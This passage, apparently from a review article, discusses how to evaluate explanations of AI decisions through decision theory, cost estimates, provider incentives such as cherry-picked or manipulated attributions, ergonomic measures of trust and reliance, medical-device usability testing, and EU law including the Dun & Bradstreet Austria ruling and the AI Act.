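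A pilot can also guide the design of the explanation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted SHAP to show which inputs give the prediction information that people's own decisions don't already contain. In an online experiment, people reduced their errors, compared with working without AI, more when they saw both this version and ordinary SHAP than when they saw ordinary SHAP alone or no explanation.

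### What the calculation depends on

The evaluator has to state the utilities, and different utilities can completely change the answer. Under this scoring rule, the score for no biopsy is also the risk above which a biopsy is worthwhile. Guo and colleagues chose 0.5 for demonstration, which means that nobody with a 45 percent risk of disease should have a biopsy. A hospital more worried about missing a cancer might set the score at 0.05. Then both groups should have a biopsy, the baseline and the benchmark are both 0.40, and the theoretical value is zero because reading the film can't change the right decision.

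The heat map would still appear to help, because radiologists who moved from 80 and 20 percent to 90 and 10 percent would improve from 0.315 to 0.345. But telling them to biopsy everyone would raise this to 0.40. Guo and colleagues treat a behavioural value above the theoretical one as a sign of a badly designed task, because just telling people the average risk could improve their performance.

When the utilities are in dispute, they suggest repeating the calculation across many thresholds and taking the worst case. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for any decision about that state. In our example, though, the film is worthless at every threshold below 10 percent or above 70 percent, so its worst-case value is zero. A hospital would learn more by testing only the range of thresholds its doctors are prepared to defend.

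The method also needs a correct answer to compare each decision with. If a patient does not have a biopsy, it may be years before anyone finds out whether he had the disease, so an evaluation needs either follow-up or old films with known outcomes. Some decisions have no agreed right answer, such as whether an applicant deserves a discretionary payment. And a patient may want to know why a doctor proposed a biopsy even if knowing would change nothing, but the calculation gives that wish no value unless the utility function includes it.

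Images and text create a statistical problem. No two radiographs are identical, so an ideal reasoner who had seen each film once with its outcome could recall every answer and score perfectly. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases, trying different numbers of groups and keeping the grouping with the highest score if it performs nearly as well on new data. The resulting benchmark applies only to the grouped cases, so a radiologist who sees a detail that the grouping discarded could beat it. They therefore advise showing participants the grouped version in any study that uses the benchmark. This is feasible for a table of blood tests, but few radiologists would accept a composite of 40 chest films in place of the patient's own.

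Doctors may also know things that are not in the data, such as how ill the patient looks. Guo and colleagues test for this by adding the doctors' choices to the ideal reasoner's inputs. If its score improves, they use the higher score as the ceiling.

### What an explanation costs

Beaudouin and colleagues list design as the first of seven costs, because no single method suits every product or legal system. Running the method can also be expensive. One practitioner interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) said a counterfactual explanation needs "a very expensive search if it's a big model". Another, whose bank used AI on a smaller scale, reported no major cost.

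A second cost is storage. To explain a decision years later, an organisation must keep a record of it, and such records can conflict with privacy. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of an automatic passport gate that stores no facial data. This protects travellers' privacy, but a traveller turned away by the gate can't find out why.

Explanations can also reveal secrets. A company may claim that its model is a trade secret, and courts then have to weigh that claim against the affected person's interest in an explanation. A bank that explains how it detects money laundering helps criminals avoid detection. Giving a reason for a decision also commits the decision-maker to applying it next time, and requiring explanations can delay new products.

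Lost accuracy can be the largest cost when an organisation replaces a complex model with one that people can understand. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured this cost for a retailer that had randomly mailed a $10 discount to some of 176,961 households. He looked for the most profitable rule that a shop assistant could state in one sentence. The best rule with three clauses selected customers who spent heavily at Christmas but not in spring, or who spent little in the previous year's holiday promotion. It earned 23 cents (7.5 percent) less per customer than the best opaque model, but 16 percent more than sending the discount to everyone. The loss arose under a strict standard that required the explanation to be the whole rule. Adding a heat map to an unchanged network does not affect the network's accuracy.

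The seven costs do not include the time an operator spends reading the explanation in every case, and researchers seldom report it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations of a software agent's behaviour took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario, and people who did not took 3.68, which was not a significant difference. Times varied so much, with standard deviations of 2.57 and 3.09 minutes, that the study could easily have missed a delay of a few seconds, which would matter if it occurred on every film in a busy radiology reading room.

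These costs can be set against the behavioural value. An explanation pays for itself if

n × (v × g − t − s − a) > F

where n is the number of decisions a year, g is the behavioural value per decision, v is what one unit of utility is worth in money, t is the cost of reading time per decision, s is the cost of computing and storage per decision, a is the expected loss per decision from reduced accuracy or secrecy, and F is the yearly cost of design and maintenance. The break-even number of decisions is F ÷ (v × g − t − s − a), if the amount in brackets is positive.

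Suppose the hospital values one unit of utility, the difference between a biopsy that finds disease and a needless one, at €2,000. The gain of 0.03 is then worth €60 per patient. Thirty seconds of a radiologist's time costs €1, computing and storage cost another €1, and the heat map doesn't affect accuracy or secrecy. With fixed costs of €58,000 a year, the heat map breaks even at 1,000 patients a year. If the gain were only 0.001, it would be worth €2 per patient, which would just cover the running costs, so the hospital could never recover the fixed costs, however many patients it had. Since a trial gives only an estimate of g, the hospital should repeat the calculation at both ends of the confidence interval.

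A hospital that switches to a simpler network has to measure any loss of accuracy separately. If both groups in its trial use the new network, the trial can't detect whether the old one was more accurate.

The formula shows whether an explanation is worth its cost to the hospital. Beaudouin and colleagues instead test for net benefit to society, which also depends on what others lose, such as patients' privacy when the hospital keeps records. An explanation can therefore be worthwhile for the organisation that provides it but not for society, or the reverse. The reverse can happen when a bank pays to explain a refusal, because much of the benefit goes to the applicant who uses the explanation to get the refusal overturned.

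### When the provider has its own interests

An organisation that chooses the explanation may want something other than a better decision. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion, a theory Kamenica and Gentzkow set out in 2011. A sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, chosen to lead a rational receiver to do what the sender wants. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats choosing which features to highlight as a problem of this kind.

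The biopsy example shows that a sender can change decisions in its own favour without lying. Suppose a clinic earns money from biopsies, and its software shows the radiologist only whether it has marked a patient as suspicious. She agrees to a biopsy when the risk is at least 50 percent. The software marks all the high-risk patients and half of the low-risk ones. The marked patients have an average risk of exactly 50 percent, so she sends them all for biopsy. Three quarters of patients now have a biopsy instead of half, and the average score falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the same as if she had no information. She can know the marking rule and still be unable to do better. Seeing the film protects her only as far as she can read it without help.

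People are easier to steer than this theory assumes. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recorded how 272 people responded to AI recommendations with feature attributions in four tasks, including predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. They trained a small network to predict people's decisions, with 65 to 79 percent accuracy depending on the task. They then used the network to search for altered attributions that would push people towards a chosen answer while still appearing to support the AI's recommendation. This did not require access to the AI itself.

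New participants saw the same recommendations with either ordinary or altered attributions. When Li and Yin altered the attributions to increase bias, for instance by pushing people to predict reoffending for Black defendants but not for white ones, participants' decisions became significantly less fair. Attributions altered to improve decisions raised performance in most tasks. Participants generally noticed nothing wrong with the explanations.

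A provider can also mislead people with true explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a woman whose bank rejects her loan application. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Both counterfactuals are faithful to the model, but only the second would give her grounds for a discrimination complaint.

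Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. The provider can avoid this charge by choosing the criterion afterwards. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. She could get it if she were a man earning €28,000, or if she were 31 and had a permanent job paying €26,000. The first explanation ranks higher if the bank prefers to change the fewest features, because it changes two rather than three. The second ranks higher if the bank prefers the smallest overall distance after rescaling (1.025 against 1.044), and it lets the bank explain the refusal without mentioning sex.

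Even auditors with full access to the procedure struggled to detect cherry-picking, because legitimate methods often differed more from each other than cherry-picked explanations did from honest ones. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) finds that providers have this freedom more generally. They can choose the explanation method, its settings and sometimes the reference data, and can influence the shape of the model's decision boundary.

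Operators may want explanations to protect themselves from blame. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) considers a clinician who misses a disease that she would have caught without the AI. If people think she deferred to the machine, she may be accused of violating medical ethics. An explanation gives her a "cover story", since she can say that she weighed the AI's reasons and made up her own mind, so she might want explanations even if they never improved a diagnosis. For image reading, the paper argues that this defence would probably not work, because reviewers could still conclude that she would have done better by giving the AI less weight.

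Requiring explanations by law does not remove these incentives. In Zhang's example, a retailer with 10 million customers would lose $2.3 million a month by adopting the one-sentence rule. If the fine for refusing is $20 million and the chance of paying it is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $2 million, so the retailer may prefer to risk the fine. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled two competing firms and found that compulsory explanation often benefits society, but that requiring full explanations could leave both firms and consumers worse off. One reason is that when firms can differ in how much they explain, they can compete on more than price and serve customers with different tastes. The result is theoretical and assumes that explanation methods cost nothing.

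Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers fix a reproducible procedure before they see any results. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, show that what the regulator asks to have explained also matters. They built a credit-scoring model from more than 500 features and data on over 200,000 borrowers. An unconstrained lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple, fully transparent model narrowed this gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse. They then let the lender keep a complex model if a short summary of it satisfied the regulator. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the summary covered the features that best described the model on average, and almost to zero when it covered those most closely related to differences between the groups.

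## What ergonomics offers: measuring what operators understand and do

If radiologists decide no better with a heat map than without one, the map's behavioural value in the economic calculation is zero. They may have ignored the map, misread it, or understood it and followed the network anyway, and each failure needs a different remedy. Ergonomists identify which failure occurred by measuring the steps between the display and the outcome.

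An AI system in a chemical plant might warn a control room operator that a cooling pump is about to fail, with an explanation that attributes the warning mainly to vibration in one bearing. The explanation can help only if she notices it and understands both what is happening to the pump and something about the AI, for instance that a loose sensor can trigger the same warning as a worn bearing. Her understanding affects how much she trusts the warning, which affects whether she relies on it and stops the pump. Stopping the pump could prevent an accident or cause a needless shutdown.

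| Step | Usual measure | How researchers take it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Viewing time | Track her eyes, or log when she opens the explanation |
| Understanding of the situation | Situation-awareness probes | Pause the task and ask what is going on |
| Understanding of the AI | Mental-model test | Ask her to predict the AI's outputs or errors on new cases |
| Mental effort | Workload scale | Ask for ratings after the task |
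| Trust | Questionnaire | Ask how far she agrees with statements about the AI |
| Reliance | Agreement, switching and two reliance ratios | Record her decision before and after the advice |
| Action | Decision time and errors | Log what she does and when |
| Result | Accuracy, harm or cost | Compare the outcome with the known right answer |

### Probes, workload and time

Situation awareness is how well an operator perceives what is happening, understands what it means and anticipates what comes next. The best-known measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s for flight simulators. The researcher freezes the simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about all three. In the plant, these might be "What is the bearing temperature?", "Is the fault in the pump or the sensor?"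 and "Will the tank overheat if the pump stops for ten minutes?" The researcher checks the answers against the simulator's records, so the score does not depend on how aware the operator believes she is.

Some questions should cover things the explanation does not mention, because an operator who studies the bearing may know more about the pump but less about the rest of the plant. Blanking the screens makes the questions partly a memory test, so some researchers leave the screens on and time the answers, assuming that an operator who knows where to look will answer quickly. Both methods interrupt the work, so researchers mostly use them in simulators. They are common in experiments on agent transparency, which vary how much operators see of an AI agent's plans and reasoning.

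The standard workload scale is the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and her own performance, each from 0 to 100. The researcher then averages the ratings, sometimes weighting them by how much each factor contributed to the load. A low score may mean that the explanation made the decision easier, or that the operator stopped reading it.

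Decision time has the same ambiguity. If an explanation cuts the average from 40 seconds to 25, the operator may be finding the evidence faster or no longer checking it. Accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong can help to show which, because it should fall if she has stopped checking but not if she is finding the evidence faster.

To test an operator's mental model of the AI, researchers usually show her new cases and ask her to predict the AI's output. Asking her to predict where the AI will be wrong is more informative, because she needs to know this before she overrides it.

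### Trust that matches the system

*Trust in automation*, a still influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is a behaviour. In their account, information about a system shapes beliefs, beliefs shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely, which becomes action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but be too busy to switch it on. When she does use it, she sees on the display what it does and revises her beliefs, so her trust changes with experience.

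Trusting automation too much or too little has caused problems. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See conclude that designers should aim for appropriate trust, and describe three ways trust can fail to match a system's capabilities.

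Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how much that trust changes when the system's capability changes. Suppose the pump-monitoring AI is right 95 percent of the time in normal running and 60 percent during start-up, but the operator expects it to be right 80 percent of the time in both. Her average trust may be about right, but its resolution is poor, so she will reject good warnings in normal running and accept bad ones during start-up. Specificity is whether she directs her trust at the right component or moment, for example by trusting the AI to detect a fault but not to identify its cause.

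An explanation that raises trust by the same amount in every case can improve calibration if people underrate the system, but it does not improve resolution. Most trust questionnaires cannot detect this because their items concern the system as a whole. For example, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses items such as "I think I can trust the AI", which participants rate from 1 to 7.

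Such ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more followed both correct and wrong advice more often. Explanations changed what people did but barely changed their average trust, which was 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without. A rise in trust is therefore not evidence of an improvement unless the researcher also knows when the AI was right.

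### Two reliance ratios

The simplest behavioural measures are agreement, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, and the switch fraction, which is the share of decisions that people change to match it. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the AI on a continuous scale. If an operator first estimates that a pump will last 10 days, the AI estimates 20, and she settles on 14, the weight of advice is 0.4 because she moved four tenths of the way. None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right.

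Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios for measuring whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. The participant decides alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, and is the share of them in which the participant's final answer is correct. Relative self-reliance is the same share for cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. The ratios leave out cases where the two agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

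Suppose the plant operator judges 100 old sensor records. In 40 cases her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and in 20 hers is right and the AI's is wrong. In the other 40 they agree from the start, correctly in 30 and wrongly in 10, and she keeps her answer. Without explanations, she switches to the right answer in 20 of the first 40 cases and keeps her right answer in 16 of the 20 where only the AI is wrong. With explanations, she switches in 28 of those 40 and keeps her answer in 8 of those 20.

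| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
| Agreement with the AI, all 100 cases | 24 + 40 = 64% | 40 + 40 = 80% |
| Correct final decisions, all 100 cases | 20 + 16 + 30 = 66% | 28 + 8 + 30 = 66% |

With explanations, the operator's agreement with the AI rises by 16 percentage points and her accuracy stays the same, but she becomes worse at telling good advice from bad. When she and the AI disagreed, she accepted 50 percent of its right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones without explanations, a gap of 30 points. With explanations she accepts 70 and 60 percent, a gap of 10 points. Her accuracy stays the same only because the AI is right in two thirds of the disagreements. If it were right in half of them, 30 out of 60, then at the same acceptance rates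 she would get 39 of the 60 right without explanations and 33 with them.

The ratios also show whether the operator improves on the AI's accuracy, which she does only if she catches more of its errors than she rejects of its correct answers. She catches 16 errors and rejects 20 correct answers without explanations, and catches 8 and rejects 12 with them. The AI alone would get 70 of the 100 cases right, so the plant would do better on average by always following it. In Guo and colleagues' framework for measuring reliance, the benchmark is the best possible combination of the person's first answers and the AI's advice. That benchmark is also 70 here, because nothing in the two answers shows which disagreements are the ones where the AI is wrong.

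Equally accurate decisions can also differ in how much harm they cause. With explanations, the operator rejects 8 fewer of the AI's correct answers but abandons 8 more correct answers of her own. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the total harm is unchanged, but plant managers who held operators responsible for catching the AI's mistakes would consider the explanations harmful.

### What experiments with the ratios have found

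Schemmer and colleagues tested 200 people on the hotel-review task that Lai and Tan had used. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw words highlighted by LIME. The AI was 86 percent accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. This removed the benefit of blind deference, which had accounted for most of the gain in Lai and Tan's experiment. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 percent. The change in relative self-reliance, from 72 to 69 percent, was not statistically significant.

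The researchers infer that the highlights did more than make people defer, since greater deference would have lowered self-reliance significantly. But the reported test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in self-reliance from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so self-reliance could have fallen by nearly as much as AI reliance rose. Final accuracy was 56 percent with highlights and 54 percent without, not a significant difference, and neither group was significantly more accurate than people had been before seeing the advice.

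Other experiments come closer to the pattern in the pump example. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people shown similar examples switched to correct advice more often than people shown feature attributions. However, those shown examples resisted wrong advice less often than people shown no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points.

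In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) used many of the measures together. Their 57 participants, who had experience with AI but were not necessarily drone operators, checked 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI had judged 14 of the alerts correctly. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another could also explore charts on a dashboard, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same explanations as the dashboard.

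| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The conversational version also had slightly higher ratings for trust, understanding and usefulness than the dashboard. A manufacturer that measured only ratings and agreement would have chosen it, although its users almost always gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted them. The size of that effect is uncertain because the AI was wrong about only six alerts, so each person's self-reliance score depends on a few decisions, and because the reported test statistic is larger than such scattered scores from 19 people per group would normally produce.

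Results that combine cases of right and wrong advice can hide this kind of problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on more than one type of data, reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference compatible with no effect. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

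Asking participants to decide before they see the AI's advice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have already thought about a case may be less inclined to over-rely on the AI, or may stick to their first answer out of habit. In a radiology department that displays the AI's marks as soon as a film opens, over-reliance could be worse than a two-step experiment suggests. Researchers can instead collect unaided decisions from other people and use them to estimate what each participant would have decided alone, but this adds estimation error.

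Researchers do not yet agree on what to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three approaches. Ten studies counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person had thought beforehand. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence on each decision was beneficial or harmful. The choice of approach can change the result considerably. In the pump example without explanations, the operator ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 14 of the 30 cases where the AI is wrong, or 47 percent. If the researcher leaves out the 10 cases where the operator had already made the same mistake, the rate is 4 out of 20, or 20 percent.

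Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, often online workers, and that seven simulated the AI. Nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Most measured reliance at a single point in time, so they cannot show how it develops over months of use, as operators learn where a system fails.

### Matching the explanation to the task

Cognitive fit theory, which the information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, offers one reason the same information helps in some tasks and not in others. The theory holds that people solve a problem by forming a mental representation of it, which depends on both the task and how the information is presented. When the presentation matches the task, people form this representation easily. Otherwise, they must first convert the information into a usable form, which takes effort and introduces errors.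 Haag (2026) applies the theory to AI in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*.

Vessey's original cases were tables and graphs. A plant operator should do better with a table when he needs the exact temperature at noon, and with a graph when he needs to know whether the temperature is rising. By the same reasoning, a heat map suits a radiologist who is searching for a nodule, because the task and the display are both spatial. It suits her less well when she has found a nodule and must decide whether it is malignant. An engineer who wants to prevent the next pump warning needs to know what to change, so a counterfactual should serve him better than a list of attributions.

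The theory therefore predicts that no form of explanation is best for every task. Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and examples across studies. This result is consistent with the prediction, but also with the form making little difference. Because researchers can easily blame a poor fit after an explanation has failed, a proper test would need them to predict which of two forms suits which of two tasks, give people both forms for both tasks, and check whether the better form changes with the task.

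### Simplified tasks and self-ratings

Liao and colleagues' doubts about simplified tasks draw on *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). The study tested whether people's predictions of an AI's output, or their ratings of its explanations, indicate how well they do in the real task. The researchers showed people photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgments of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. One kind of explanation showed four meals the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

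In one experiment, 183 people had to predict what the AI would decide, using explanations that showed either similar meals or lists of ingredients. They were right 64 percent of the time with either kind. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, and 62 percent said they would prefer to use that version. They also rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding.

In another experiment, 102 different people had to judge the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation. This time 63 percent preferred the ingredient lists, which they also trusted more. But when the AI was wrong, they judged 63 percent of meals correctly if the explanation showed similar meals and 48 percent if it listed ingredients. When the AI was right, they were about equally accurate with both.

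The prediction task did not reveal the 15-point difference in how well people coped with the AI's errors, and in the real task people gave higher ratings to the explanation that did worse. Asking people how well they understood the AI would not have revealed the difference either, because their answers were similar for both kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two tasks gave different results because people paid different amounts of attention to the explanations. People had to study an explanation to predict the AI's output, but they could skip it when judging a meal. They may have found the ingredient lists too much work, accepted the AI's answer, and taken the detail as a sign of competence.

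The researchers then asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud, a standard way of finding out how people use software. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention, but 11 people, most of them graduate students, are too few to establish this.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and obtained the same main results. But they tested only two explanations, using a simulated AI and a low-stakes task, so the findings do not show that simplified tasks always mislead. A hospital could reasonably use a simplified task to discard heat maps that nobody understands, as long as it tests the remaining ones on real decisions.

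### Learning from medical-device tests

Manufacturers of infusion pumps and other medical devices already have to show that people can use them safely. The international standard IEC 62366 and 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describe similar procedures. The manufacturer first identifies who will use the device, where, and what they could do wrong. It then picks out the critical tasks, those in which a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. It improves the design through small trials, then runs a validation test. In this test, representative users carry out the critical tasks with the final version, under realistic conditions and with no more training than they would normally get.

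Observers record mistakes, near misses and difficulties, and afterwards ask the users what went wrong. They do not help during the test or ask users to think aloud. The FDA guidance rules out thinking aloud at this stage because it does not reflect how people use a device in practice. There is no fixed pass mark. If a mistake could cause serious harm, the manufacturer has to work out why it happened and whether a better design would prevent it.

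A test team can apply the same procedure to an explanation. A radiologist might misread a score of 0.82 as an 82 percent chance of cancer, assume an unmarked film shows no cancer, or stop searching once she has checked the highlighted spot. The team could prepare films that test for each error, such as one with a harmless scar highlighted and a tumour elsewhere left unmarked. Radiologists would then read these films at their normal pace, mixed in with ordinary ones.

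The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one radiologist in ten would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent. For a mistake that one in a hundred would make, the chance is only 14 percent, so a test in which no one errs does not rule out rare mistakes.

Validation also has no comparison group, so a heat map could pass because nobody misuses it, even if it improves nothing. An evaluator can fix this by keeping the critical tasks and adding a condition in which radiologists see the AI's output without the heat map. The study needs enough radiologists to show whether they miss the unmarked tumour more or less often with the heat map.

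## What law offers: the purposes an explanation must serve

When the law requires an explanation, lawmakers and courts often state whom it should protect and what that person should be able to do with it. An operator may need it to oversee the system. An affected person may need it to correct wrong data, contest a decision or prove that someone broke the law. An evaluator can then test whether people who receive the explanation manage to do these things, much as device makers test their products against a list of tasks that users must be able to perform safely.

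### The refused phone contract

The most detailed account of such a duty is in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

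CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court claiming that anything more was a trade secret. In 2019 the court found that this was not enough for her to understand how her score had come about. The company disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it considered the company's duty fulfilled. CK challenged the refusal before a Vienna court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

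The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong. That information showed CK to have very good credit standing, although the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay €10 a month. An expert the court appointed thought she should receive the data used about her (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. So that she could check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

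The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in those data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

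The Court based this partly on the wording of the GDPR in different languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for "useful" information, the Romanian for "relevant" information, and the English word "meaningful" can suggest that the information should be both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It concluded that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. According to the heading of the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision".

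Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain a decision. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

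### Turning the ruling into tests

The law requires an explanation to be faithful, because of the words "actually applied", and useful, because its purpose is to help people contest the decision. An explanation can have either property without the other, so an evaluator needs to test both.

The first test needs only the model. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that he would have got the loan with €200 more income a month. The tester adds €200 to the monthly income in his record, changes nothing else and runs the model again. If it still rejects him, the explanation is false. A similar test could have exposed the problem in Vienna. If weighting CK's data equally produces a very good score, equal weighting cannot be the rule that led to the refusal. CK could not run this test herself, but an authority or court with access to the model could.

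To test understanding, the evaluator can ask applicants which of their data the lender used and whether €100 more would have been enough. Correct answers show that the applicants understood the explanation, but not that anyone could use it to challenge a mistake.

To test whether an explanation helps people recognise mistakes, an evaluator can give participants refusals based on prepared files. Half the files contain an error that caused the refusal, such as another person's unpaid bill, and the other half are correct. Some participants receive only the refusal, and others also receive the explanation. Suppose that 20 percent of participants object after a bare refusal, whether or not their file contains an error. If the explanation raises this to 60 percent among those with an error and 25 percent among the rest, it helps people recognise mistakes. If it raises both figures to 60 percent,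 it has only made people more inclined to object. The GDPR lets people contest correct decisions too, but the extra objections would not be evidence that the explanation helped them find errors.

An objection also has to reach someone who will act on it. If 60 people correctly identify the incorrect bill but the lender's staff reverse only 6 of the refusals, the review failed even though the explanation was good enough. An evaluator who recorded only the number of reversals would wrongly blame the explanation. Some experiments with affected people measure trust, but this cannot replace any of these tests, because someone who trusts a wrong refusal has little reason to contest it.

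### Who can claim an explanation under EU law

The right that CK used is in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It is tied to Article 22, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

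"Solely" covers more decisions than it seems to. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The patient in the biopsy example still probably has no claim under Article 15(1)(h), because a radiologist makes the decision, but he might have one if she approved whatever the network flagged. Measuring how often radiologists override the network therefore also gives a hospital evidence about which rights its patients have.

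The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it (the deployer) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, interpret its output correctly and override it. Neither article entitles the affected person to an explanation.

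Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the decision based on the AI's output. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services, with the exception of critical infrastructure.

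It also does not apply where other EU laws already provide such a right. Górski argues that this excludes credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive entitles applicants to a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever the assessment involves automated processing.

Article 86 does not entitle the biopsy patient to an explanation either, because diagnostic software typically counts as high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device. Articles 13 and 14 protect his radiologist's ability to oversee the network, but he depends on what she tells him and on national rules about informed consent. A hospital could therefore meet all the AI Act's explanation duties without anyone having tested whether patients understand what they are told.

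Industrial and military systems are also exceptions. Most of the Act's requirements for AI in machinery will move into the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Plant operators will then have to rely on that regulation to claim an interpretable warning from an AI-equipped machine. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, which states assess through other procedures, such as legal reviews of new weapons.

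### When the AI Act duties apply

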